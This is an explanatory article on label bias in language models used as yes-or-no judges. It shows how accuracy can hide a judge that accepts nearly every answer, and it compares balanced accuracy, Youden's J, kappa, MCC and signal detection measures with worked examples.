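# Label bias in language models used as judges: when a model accepts every answer as correct, and how to measure it

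## What does it mean for a judge to accept every answer?

Researchers often use one language model, the judge, to mark the answers of another, the answering model. They show the judge a question and an answer, and it replies that the answer is correct or incorrect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

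Some judges show label bias, a tendency to favour one verdict, by replying "correct" more often than the answers deserve. In the extreme case, a judge replies "correct" to every answer, and a researcher learns nothing from its verdicts.

### Why language models grade answers

Marking is easy when only one string is correct, because a short script can check whether a reply to a multiple-choice question is "C". Free text is harder to mark because a correct answer has many paraphrases and nobody can list them all in advance, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Scripts that look for an exact match reject correct answers that use different words. Multiple choice avoids this problem but tests something easier. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question,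 and it scored 83% on a test with two options per question.

People can mark free text well, but slowly. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 person-hours to mark the feedback that five models had written on 366 faulty student programs. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent roughly 800 hours labelling 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating a computer. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the most accurate judges they tested, could judge the same recordings for about $100.

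Language models are now routinely used as judges. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a widely used test of 2,500 expert-level questions, uses OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each answer with the official one, partly because a script might reject a fraction when the official answer is the equivalent decimal.

A judge can give a score out of ten, choose the better of two answers, or settle a yes-or-no question, and Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat these as separate formats. The subject here is the yes-or-no format, with one answer at a time. A prompt might read:

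> Question: Who were the five Tudor monarchs, leaving out Lady Jane Grey?
> Reference answer (the order does not matter): Elizabeth I, Mary I, Edward VI, Henry VIII, Henry VII.
> Answer to be judged: Henry VII, James I, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I.
> Reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

The right verdict is "incorrect", since James I was a Stuart and Henry VIII is missing. The Tudor example comes from *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), which instructed its judges to reply with only "correct" or "incorrect". Other researchers leave out the reference answer, so the judge has to determine what is true without it. Some also use the judge's probabilities instead of a written reply. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) compared the probabilities that the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its next word and took the more probable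 one as the verdict.

### Verdict against truth

An answer is either correct or incorrect, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict "correct"** | true positive (TP) | false acceptance, or false positive (FP) |
| **Verdict "incorrect"** | false rejection, or false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

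"Truth" in the column headings usually means a label from people the researcher trusts, and people do not always agree. On the trivia questions Thakur and colleagues used, each human marker matched the majority about 98.5% of the time. Two people marked answers about videos for Ahmad and colleagues, and they agreed on 85% of one set.

With N for the total number of answers, and the abbreviations standing for the count in each cell, four quantities follow:

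- **Base rate** is the share of all answers that really are correct: (TP + FN) / N. It describes the answers and has nothing to do with the judge.
- **Acceptance rate** is the share of all answers that the judge calls correct: (TP + FP) / N.
- **Recall** is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts: TP / (TP + FN). Medical statisticians call it sensitivity, and many papers call it the true positive rate.
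- **Specificity** is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects: TN / (TN + FP). Its other name is the true negative rate.

Recall uses only the left-hand column of the table and specificity only the right-hand one. The rate of false rejection among correct answers is 1 minus recall, and the rate of false acceptance among incorrect answers is 1 minus specificity. A judge's acceptances consist of correct answers that it rightly passed and incorrect ones that it let through, so

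acceptance rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose an answering model has produced ten answers, six of them correct. The base rate is 0.6. Three imaginary judges mark them:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted (of 6) | Incorrect answers accepted (of 4) | Acceptance rate | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Always accepts | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
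| Always rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The judge that accepts every answer has the same recall as the perfect judge, so a test that uses only correct answers can't distinguish them. Its failure appears in the specificity column, while that of the judge that rejects every answer appears in the recall column. Researchers therefore combine the two numbers, either by averaging them (balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for both of these failing judges) or by adding them and subtracting 1 (Youden's J, which is 0 for both).

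### A lean, in either direction

Label bias is a judge's tendency to give one verdict more often than the answers warrant, whatever their content. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any language model's preference for certain answers regardless of the input. The two constant judges in the table are the extreme cases, and most real judges with label bias sometimes give the other verdict.

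The first sign of label bias is a gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the base rate of acceptable answers. Ahmad and colleagues had a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, mark 200 answers to questions about videos. By the human labels, 113 of the answers were acceptable. In one run, three of the four worked examples in the judge's prompt ended in the verdict "Yes", and the judge leaned strongly towards "Yes" as well, accepting 172 of the 200 answers. It accepted 106 of the 113 good answers, a recall of 0.94, and rejected only 21 of the 87 bad ones, a specificity of 0.24.

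With two "Yes" and two "No" examples in the prompt, the same judge accepted 111 of the same 200 answers in one run, close to the 113 that were correct. It was still wrong about 82 answers, with 40 false acceptances and 42 false rejections. The judge had almost no label bias in this run, but it lacked discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Real judges can come very close to accepting everything. Sun and colleagues asked 27 models whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks, and set aside 284 hard cases, about 70% of them failures. On these cases, one open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, recognised 98.8% of the successes but only 1.5% of the failures, or about three out of nearly 200. On the full set of 1,019 recordings, it recognised 46% of the failures, so how close a judge comes to accepting everything depends on the cases it is given.

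Even a slight preference for one label can lead a model to give the same verdict every time. Reif and Schwartz give the example of a model whose average probabilities are 55% for one label and 45% for the other. If the favoured label is more probable on every input, and the model always outputs the more probable label, its answer is always the same.

A judge can also be biased towards rejecting answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with human markers on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. True positives made up 61.2% of the answers, false rejections 10.8%, false acceptances 0.9% and true negatives 27.1%. The base rate is therefore 72% and the acceptance rate 62%, with a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. The judge tended to reject answers that were factually correct but lacked detail, which a human marker would have accepted.

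Thakur and colleagues estimate how far a judge leans towards one verdict. They assume that it gives the right verdict with probability *c*, and that in the remaining cases it says "correct" with probability *p*, whatever the answer. A *p* of 0.5 means that it leans towards neither verdict. Llama-2 70B had a *p* of 0.99 and JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specially for judging, had 0.19, although their values of *c* were nearly the same (0.66 and 0.68). Under these assumptions, recall is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p* and specificity is *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). The estimates imply a recall of almost 1 and a specificity of 0.66 for Llama-2 70B, against 0.74 and 0.94 for JudgeLM-7B. The two judges are about equally reliable as measured by *c*, but Llama-2 70B errs mainly by accepting wrong answers and JudgeLM-7B by rejecting correct ones. Most of the other judges in the study had a *p* well above 0.5.

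### Names for the habit, and other things with similar names

Label bias toward accepting answers has several names. Thakur and colleagues and Sun and colleagues call it "leniency bias". Jain and colleagues use "agreeableness" for the combination of high recall and low specificity that they found in most of their 14 judges. Ahmad and colleagues use "positivity bias" alongside "leniency".

Two further terms come from research on questionnaires. "Response bias" is any preference for one of the available options, and "acquiescence bias" is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for acquiescence bias in yes-or-no classification. In one task, a neutrally worded prompt produced 1,279 positive labels for 1,337 items, and 593 of those positive labels were wrong. A prompt phrased in terms of disagreement produced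 753 positive labels.

Language models do not always favour "Yes". *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open models on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, short stories and everyday facts, with equal numbers of true "Yes" and "No" answers, and found that all of them leaned moderately towards "No". *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for judging the sentiment of a text. The share of positive judgements fell from 39.9% to 24.6% when models had to choose between two categories instead of rating on a continuous scale. "Yes" meant positive in some prompts and "No" meant positive in others, so the study could estimate the lean towards the negative category separately from the lean towards the word "No". None of these models was marking another model's answer, so the results do not contradict the leniency of judges. They do give a reason to distinguish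 a lean towards the word "Yes" from a lean towards accepting answers, because a judge that favours "Yes" will reject too many answers if the prompt asks "Is this answer wrong?"

Label bias is also distinct from three better-known faults, all of which Zheng and colleagues examined:

- Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it stands, often first, so it needs at least two answers side by side and cannot arise when the judge sees only one.
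- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers, even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate.
- Self-enhancement bias is a judge's preference for answers that it wrote itself.

Verbosity bias and self-enhancement bias can still raise the acceptance rate of a judge that sees one answer at a time, if the answers are long or the judge generated them. Unlike label bias in the strict sense, these biases depend on the answer's properties.

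"Label" can also, confusingly, mean the name of the model that supposedly wrote a text, as it does in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025). In that study, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the best of several blog posts, which sometimes carried the wrong model's name. Claude picked its own posts 60% of the time when they carried its name and about 18% when they carried Gemini's. This bias depends on which model the judge believes wrote the text, and a judge without it could still accept every answer.

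### What an accept-everything judge does to scores

When researchers use a judge to score an answering model, they normally report the acceptance rate as the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work through the extreme case in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A judge with a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, which accepts every answer, gives an acceptance rate of 1 whatever the model's true accuracy. A model that gets 30% of its answers right and a model that gets 90% right both receive a perfect score, so researchers can't use the judge to tell which model is better or whether a new version has improved on the old one.

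A judge that accepts most wrong answers, but not all, still shrinks the gaps between models' scores. If the video judge, with a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.24, kept those rates for every answering model, the 30% model would score about 81% and the 90% model about 92%. A true gap of 60 points would shrink to about 11.

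## Why can a judge with high accuracy still be useless?

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels and reporting its accuracy, the share of verdicts that match. When most of the answers in the test are correct, a judge can score above 90% while accepting nearly every answer, including most of the wrong ones.

### What accuracy averages

A verdict matches the label if it is a true positive or a true negative, so accuracy is (TP + TN) / N. True positives make up base rate × recall of all the answers, and true negatives make up (1 − base rate) × specificity. Therefore

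accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) expresses accuracy as a weighted average of recall and specificity. The weights are the shares of correct and wrong answers in the test, so they don't depend on the judge. If half the answers are correct, recall and specificity count equally. If 92.5% are correct, recall has a weight of 0.925 and specificity 0.075, so recall counts about twelve times as much. A judge that went from catching none of the wrong answers to catching all of them, with the same recall, would gain only 7.5 percentage points of accuracy.

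A judge that always accepts has an accuracy equal to the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. Another judge beats that accuracy only if it rejects more wrong answers than correct ones, which is hard when wrong answers are rare. With a base rate of 92.5% and a recall of 0.96, a judge needs a specificity of about 0.49 to match the accuracy of one that always accepts.

Meteorologists ran into the same problem in the 1880s. Sergeant John Finley forecast whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions of the United States, and claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were right. A critic, Gilbert, replied that Finley could have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time (Stephenson, *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, 2000). Finley still had some skill, because he forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a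 page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR. The constant forecast would have missed all 51.

### One thousand answers

Jain and colleagues tested judges on human-labelled data in which only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (recall) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity). Their overall accuracy was often high anyway, because so little of the feedback was invalid.

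A judge at the edge of those ranges has a recall of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25. If it grades 1,000 answers, of which 925 are correct, it accepts 888 of the correct answers and rejects the other 37. Of the 75 incorrect answers, it rejects about 19 and accepts about 56 (the figures below use the unrounded averages, 18.75 and 56.25). Its accuracy is 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25, or about 90.7%.

| Measure | Example judge | Judge that always accepts |
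|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.925 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | 0.21 | 0 |

The example judge is less accurate than the constant judge because it rejects 37 correct answers and only 19 wrong ones. About two in three of its rejections are mistaken.

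Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 888 / 944.25, or about 94%. It is high mainly because 92.5% of all the answers were correct to begin with, and the judge raised that share by only 1.5 percentage points.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The formula leaves out true negatives, so rejecting a wrong answer affects F1 only by avoiding a false positive. F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. Switching the positive class from "correct" to "incorrect" lowers the example judge's F1 from 0.95 to 0.29 and the always-accepting judge's from 0.96 to 0, even though no verdict changes. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that both accuracy and F1 can be inflated on unbalanced data.

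Cohen's kappa corrects observed agreement for the agreement expected by chance, using the formula (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). The example judge accepts 94.4% of all answers. If it accepted that share at random, it would still agree with the labels on 0.925 × 0.9443 + 0.075 × 0.0557 of the answers, or about 87.8%. Its kappa is therefore (0.907 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or 0.24. For the always-accepting judge, observed and chance agreement are both 92.5%, so kappa is 0.

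Specificity shows the problem directly. Kappa, balanced accuracy and J show it by placing the example judge not far above a judge with no information. A reader who saw only accuracy, precision and F1 would think the example judge was good.

Accuracy can also rank real judges questionably. Of the 14 that Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest recall, 83.8%, and the highest specificity, 53.5%. When 92.5% of answers are correct, those rates give an accuracy of about 81.5%, nine points below the example judge, even though Gemini's J is higher, at 0.37 compared with 0.21.

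A lenient judge can raise its accuracy by becoming more lenient. Suppose the example judge reversed half of its rejections at random. Recall would rise to 0.98 and specificity would fall to 0.125. Accuracy would rise from 90.7% to 91.6%, even though random reversals only discard information, and J would halve. Stephenson made the same kind of change to Finley's tornado forecasts by randomly withdrawing about half of the warnings. The share of correct forecasts rose from 96.6% to 97.4%, while J fell from 0.52 to 0.26.

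### Why a balanced test set is not enough

One remedy is to test the judge on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and the example judge's score drops from 90.7% to 60.5%.

Even on a balanced set, accuracy doesn't show whether a judge leans toward accepting or rejecting. A judge that accepts every answer scores 50%, and so does one that flips a coin. The two also have the same balanced accuracy, J and kappa. F1 differs, but it is higher for the judge that always accepts (0.67, against 0.5 for the coin flip), so it misleads anyone worried about leniency. Only recall and specificity show how each judge behaves. They are 1 and 0 for the judge that always accepts, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the coin flip.

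The same thing happens with judges that can partly tell correct answers from incorrect ones. One judge might accept every correct answer and half of the incorrect ones, while another classifies three-quarters of each kind correctly. Both have 75% accuracy on a balanced set and a J of 0.5. If they mark an answering model that is right 30% of the time, the first gives it a score of 65% and the second gives it 40%.

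### How J shrinks a real difference

Those two judges give the model different scores, but they would measure an improvement as the same size. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use this fact to argue for balanced accuracy. They argue that because developers mostly use judges to compare models, the best measure of a judge is the one that best predicts how well it will make those comparisons.

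The derivation is short. The judge's reported score is its acceptance rate, and collecting the terms that contain the base rate, which is the answering model's true score, gives

reported score = J × true score + (1 − specificity).

Lee and colleagues derive the same straight line. If two answering models face the same judge, and its recall and specificity are the same for both, the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

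reported difference = J × true difference.

The example judge has a J of 0.21. It gives a model with a true score of 50% a score of 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.75, or 85.5%, and a model with a true score of 70% a score of 89.7%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 4.2 points. The video judge described earlier, with a J of 0.18, shrinks gaps for the same reason. If the judge's recall and specificity are known, the formula can be inverted to recover the true scores, as long as J is not zero.

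A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from noise. If people marked the answers without error, about 46 answers per model would be enough for the 20-point gap to be twice its standard error. The 4.2-point gap that the example judge reports would need about 490 per model. A developer who runs the usual few hundred test questions could easily miss the 20-point improvement.

Collot and colleagues require that a measure not change with the base rate of the labelled set, not depend on which class is called positive, and take account of performance on both classes. J and balanced accuracy meet all three requirements. They rank judges identically, since balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, but Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy because its 0-to-1 scale is more familiar. Independence from the base rate matters because labelled sets are rarely balanced. The next table shows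 what happens to the example judge's figures when only the share of correct answers changes.

| Share of answers that are correct | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.5% | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 92.5% | 90.7% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 95.3% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Collot and colleagues add two cases from their own work, one about safety violations and one about whether responses followed a required format. Each labelled set had 1,000 responses. In both cases the positive class is a violation, so a lenient judge, one that lets bad responses through, has low recall in their tables. Under the convention used here, the same judge would have low specificity. J and balanced accuracy are the same under both conventions.

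| | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, judge A | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Case 1, judge B | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Case 2, judge A | 50 of 200 | 20 of 800 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Case 2, judge B | 40 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

In the first case, judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), while judge A scores higher only on balanced accuracy and J. A judge that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either. The example is convincing because judge B misses 43% of the violations. The second case is much closer, because judge A catches ten more violations but also raises twenty false alarms. A team that had to investigate every alarm by hand might reasonably prefer judge B, whose alarms were all genuine.

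Their broader evidence is a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five answering models. The judges' recall and false-alarm rates were drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the models' true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. For each measure, they picked the judge that scored highest on a labelled set, then checked whether that judge also ordered the most pairs of models correctly.

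| Measure used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The loss from using accuracy was twice the loss from using balanced accuracy. When violations were very rare (0.5% to 5% of the labelled set) rather than common, the loss from using accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from using balanced accuracy grew only slightly.

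The order of the four measures is believable, but the percentages will not carry over to real projects. The simulation drew both rates uniformly, so half of its judges are worse than guessing, and few developers choose among judges like that. The paper also reports 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples in one place but 2,000 of each in another. More importantly, each simulated judge had the same error rates for all five models. J is exactly the multiplier under that condition, so the simulation could not test what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. Collot and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and mention that it could fail if judges favour their own model family.

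### What one number leaves out

J measures how much of a true difference between models remains in the reported scores, but not whether the judge mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. A judge with a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.96 has the same J as the example judge, 0.21. It would give models with true scores of 50% and 70% scores of 14.5% and 18.7%, while the example judge gives them 85.5% and 89.7%. Anyone who reads those scores as estimates of quality, or acts on individual verdicts, needs to know which of the two judges produced them.

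Collot and colleagues considered reporting only recall and specificity but decided against it, because one judge may have better recall and another better specificity, which leaves unclear which to use. That is a fair reason to rank judges by a single number, but both rates still belong in the report. Collot and colleagues also advise looking at the full table of outcomes and the error rates for each class. They give the example of a safety team that wants very high recall on violations and will accept more false alarms to get it.

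Using J also means assuming how bad a false acceptance is relative to a false rejection. When the statistician William Youden proposed the index for medical tests in 1950, he wrote that it assumes false positives are as undesirable as false negatives. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this holds for individual errors only when the two classes are the same size. J weighs the two error rates equally, but a single error changes the rate more in the smaller class. In the 1,000-answer example, one more false acceptance lowers specificity by 1/75 and one more false rejection lowers recall by 1/925, so J treats the false acceptance as about twelve times as bad. On a set with 925 wrong answers and 75 correct ones, J would treat the false rejection as about twelve times as bad.

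Nobody chose those weights. Smits finds it hard to imagine that a cancer doctor would regard a missed lung tumour differently in men and in women just because the disease is more common in men. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (2025), on the use of Youden's index in medicine, adds that which diagnostic error matters more is a clinical decision, not a statistical one. For language models used as judges, the harm of an error likewise depends on how the judge is used. A false acceptance may do little harm in a rough comparison of two models, but a lot if the judge is the last check before an answer reaches a customer.

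Chicco and colleagues object that J can be high even when one kind of verdict is almost always wrong, because it uses only recall and specificity. In their example, adapted here to judging, 10 of 100,010 answers are incorrect. The judge catches 9 of the 10 but also rejects 10,000 correct answers. J is 0.8 and balanced accuracy is 0.9, yet fewer than one rejection in a thousand is right. They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between verdicts and labels, which is 0.03 in this example. MCC is high only if recall and specificity are high and both kinds of verdict are usually right. Finley's forecasts show a milder case of the same problem with J. His J was a respectable 0.52, but CAWCR calculates that 72% of his tornado warnings were false alarms.

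MCC would not replace J for comparing judges, though, because it changes with the base rate, as Chicco and colleagues concede. They show that a classifier with better recall and specificity than its rival can have the lower MCC if its test set is less balanced, and they recommend J for comparing classifiers across datasets. They also hold that only J, or balanced accuracy, measures how far a classifier is from guessing. A student who copies the correct answers to a quarter of a yes-or-no exam and guesses the rest will have a J of 0.25, whatever the share of "yes" among the correct answers or the guesses. Thakur and colleagues model a judge in the same way, and the *c* they estimate, the probability that the judge gives the right verdict without guessing, equals J.

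### Should agreement be corrected for chance?

The example judge's kappa was suitably low, and many researchers recommend kappa or a similar statistic, such as Scott's pi, which Thakur and colleagues prefer to percent agreement. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether judges change their verdicts when a prompt is reworded, reports kappa alongside raw agreement because a judge that almost always answers "YES" will agree with itself under any wording. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which studies models' errors on satellite and aerial images, uses kappa for yes-or-no labels partly because near-constant predictions score badly on it.

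The largest case for kappa comes from comparisons between two answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three sets of paired answers and found that kappa was lower than raw agreement for every judge on every set. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, the gap was between 34 and 41 points. The best judge on this set, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance correction can't account for all of that gap, because 84.9% agreement on an evenly split choice between two options would give a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, which probably explains the rest of the gap. On RewardBench, where each pair has one preferred answer, the average gap was about 10 points.

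Collot and colleagues object to kappa for two reasons. The first is that kappa measures how consistently two raters label the same items, whereas a test of a judge is meant to measure how often the judge is right, and that there is no need to correct for chance when the truth is known. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because human markers do not always agree on the truth. J also corrects for chance, since it is zero for a judge that guesses.

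Their second objection, that kappa depends on the base rate, is stronger. When one class is rare, kappa can fall towards zero even for a judge that does well on that class. With the same recall and specificity, the example judge's kappa is 0.24 when 92.5% of the answers are correct and 0.08 when 99% are. A team that tested two such judges, one on each set, would think the first was three times as good. On a balanced set, kappa equals J, so reporting both adds no information.

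*Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) shows that even when two classifiers face the same labels, the worse one can sometimes have the higher kappa. The paper also cites several researchers who still find kappa useful, provided that the reader knows how often each rater uses each label. For a judge, that means publishing the acceptance rate and the base rate next to kappa. Readers can then calculate recall and specificity for any one labelled set from its three figures.

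## How can a bias towards one verdict be told apart from poor judgement?

A judge with low specificity accepts many incorrect answers, either because it cannot detect the errors or because it detects signs of them and accepts the answers anyway. In the first case, the judge needs more ability or more information, such as a reference answer, but in the second it may only need to be stricter.

### A score and a threshold

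Suppose a judge gives each answer an internal score for how correct it looks, and accepts every answer above some threshold. Correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. The less they overlap, the better the judge discriminates between them. If the threshold drops, the judge accepts more of both the correct and the incorrect answers, so recall rises and specificity falls.

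A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false acceptance rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, recall on the vertical axis, and one point for each possible threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the judge rejects everything, to the top right, where it accepts everything. If the scores don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the curve follows the diagonal between those corners. The better they distinguish them, the more the curve bends towards the top left. Youden's J is the height of a point above the diagonal, as Collot and colleagues note, so it depends on the threshold as well as on the curve.

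The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them perfectly.

If a judge returns only verdicts, a researcher can measure only one point on its ROC curve. To separate discrimination from threshold, the researcher has to assume a shape for the rest of the curve, and the two usual assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions.

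### Knowing or guessing

Thakur and colleagues treat a judge as knowing the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guessing "correct" with probability P_plus (called *c* and *p* earlier; *c* has another meaning below). The judge can accept a correct answer either by knowing or by guessing, but it accepts an incorrect answer only by guessing:

recall = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_plus

false acceptance rate = (1 − P_c) × P_plus

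Subtracting the second line from the first gives P_c = recall − false acceptance rate, which is J. P_plus is then the false acceptance rate divided by 1 − P_c.

The appendix in which Thakur and colleagues derive their estimates agrees, although the notation hides it. Their "true positive rate" t_P and "true negative rate" t_N are shares of all answers, so t_P is the base rate *s* times recall, and t_N is (1 − *s*) times specificity. Their final formula, P_c = t_P/*s* + t_N/(1 − *s*) − 1, is therefore J. (A sentence in the derivation misprints 1 − P_plus as 1 − P_c, but the equation after it is right.)

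On the ROC plot, all judges with the same P_c lie on a straight line parallel to the diagonal. Changing P_plus moves a judge along that line without changing J.

The assumption that a judge's lapses are random guesses is questionable. If they were, a judge would accept blatant errors as often as subtle ones, and the same paper contains evidence against this. Thakur and colleagues sorted one answering model's errors by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively. Because the lapses are concentrated on near misses, the judges seem more likely to be scoring answers by degree than guessing at random.

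Thakur and colleagues checked their estimates by comparing P_c with Scott's pi across judges, and found a correlation of 0.98. Because both statistics are calculated from the same four counts, the check shows that P_c tracks agreement with people but does not test the guessing assumption.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, starts from the graded score instead. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it to study whether language models know when to act. With "correct" as the signal, their formulas become

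d′ = z(recall) − z(false acceptance rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative *c* means the judge is biased towards accepting answers.

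These formulas assume that the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Each value of d′ then gives one bowed ROC curve, with an AUC of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z.

The criterion reflects every cause of a bias towards one verdict, including a bias towards a particular word. Dong and colleagues separated word bias from a bias against acting by also asking questions in reverse, so that "No" meant "act". Of 16 models that seemed biased against acting, four had a strong bias towards the word "No", and their thresholds were nearly neutral once the researchers removed its effect. The other twelve were still biased against acting.

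The criterion *c* also depends on the test. If the incorrect answers in one test are subtler than in another, the judge gives them a higher average score, which raises the midpoint between the averages for correct and incorrect answers. A judge with the same threshold then gets a more negative *c*, so Dong and colleagues warn against comparing *c* across benchmarks.

### Two judges, two conclusions

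Judge A below is the example judge from the discussion of accuracy. Judge B has the recall and specificity that Jain and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other rows are calculated here from those two rates.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.838 |
| Specificity | 0.25 | 0.535 |
| J, or P_c | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| P_plus | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| d′ | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| *c* | −1.21 | −0.45 |

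For judge A, z(0.96) is 1.751 and z(0.75) is 0.674. Their difference is d′, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is *c*. For judge B, the two z values are 0.986 and −0.088.

Judge B discriminates far better than judge A when measured by J, but the two discriminate equally well when measured by d′ and differ mainly in their thresholds. The measures disagree because judges with the same d′ lie on a bowed curve, and J changes along it. With a d′ of 1.08, J reaches its maximum of 0.41 at a *c* of 0, where recall and specificity are both about 0.70, and falls to zero at either end. Judge A is far towards the accepting end, so its J is low. Under the guessing model, the curves are replaced by straight lines along which J is constant, so the whole drop in J counts as poorer discrimination.

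The two models predict different recall for judge A if it becomes stricter until its specificity reaches judge B's 0.535. Its recall would be 0.84, the same as judge B's, under equal normal distributions, but only 0.675 under the guessing model. A single pair of rates cannot show which model is right, but a second point on judge A's curve could.

Even within signal detection theory, the comparison between the judges depends on the assumption that the scores of correct and incorrect answers are equally spread out. If the scores of correct answers were one and a half times as spread out as those of incorrect ones, the stricter judge A would have a recall of 0.89 and beat judge B. If the scores of incorrect answers were instead the more spread out by that factor, judge A's recall would be 0.73. The match between the judges' d′ values to within 0.01 is also partly luck, because if each judge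 had marked 1,000 separate answers, only 75 of them incorrect, the difference between those values would have a standard error of about 0.23.

At its current threshold, judge A still shrinks true differences more than judge B does, because its J is lower. The similar d′ suggests only that judge A might do as well as judge B with a different threshold.

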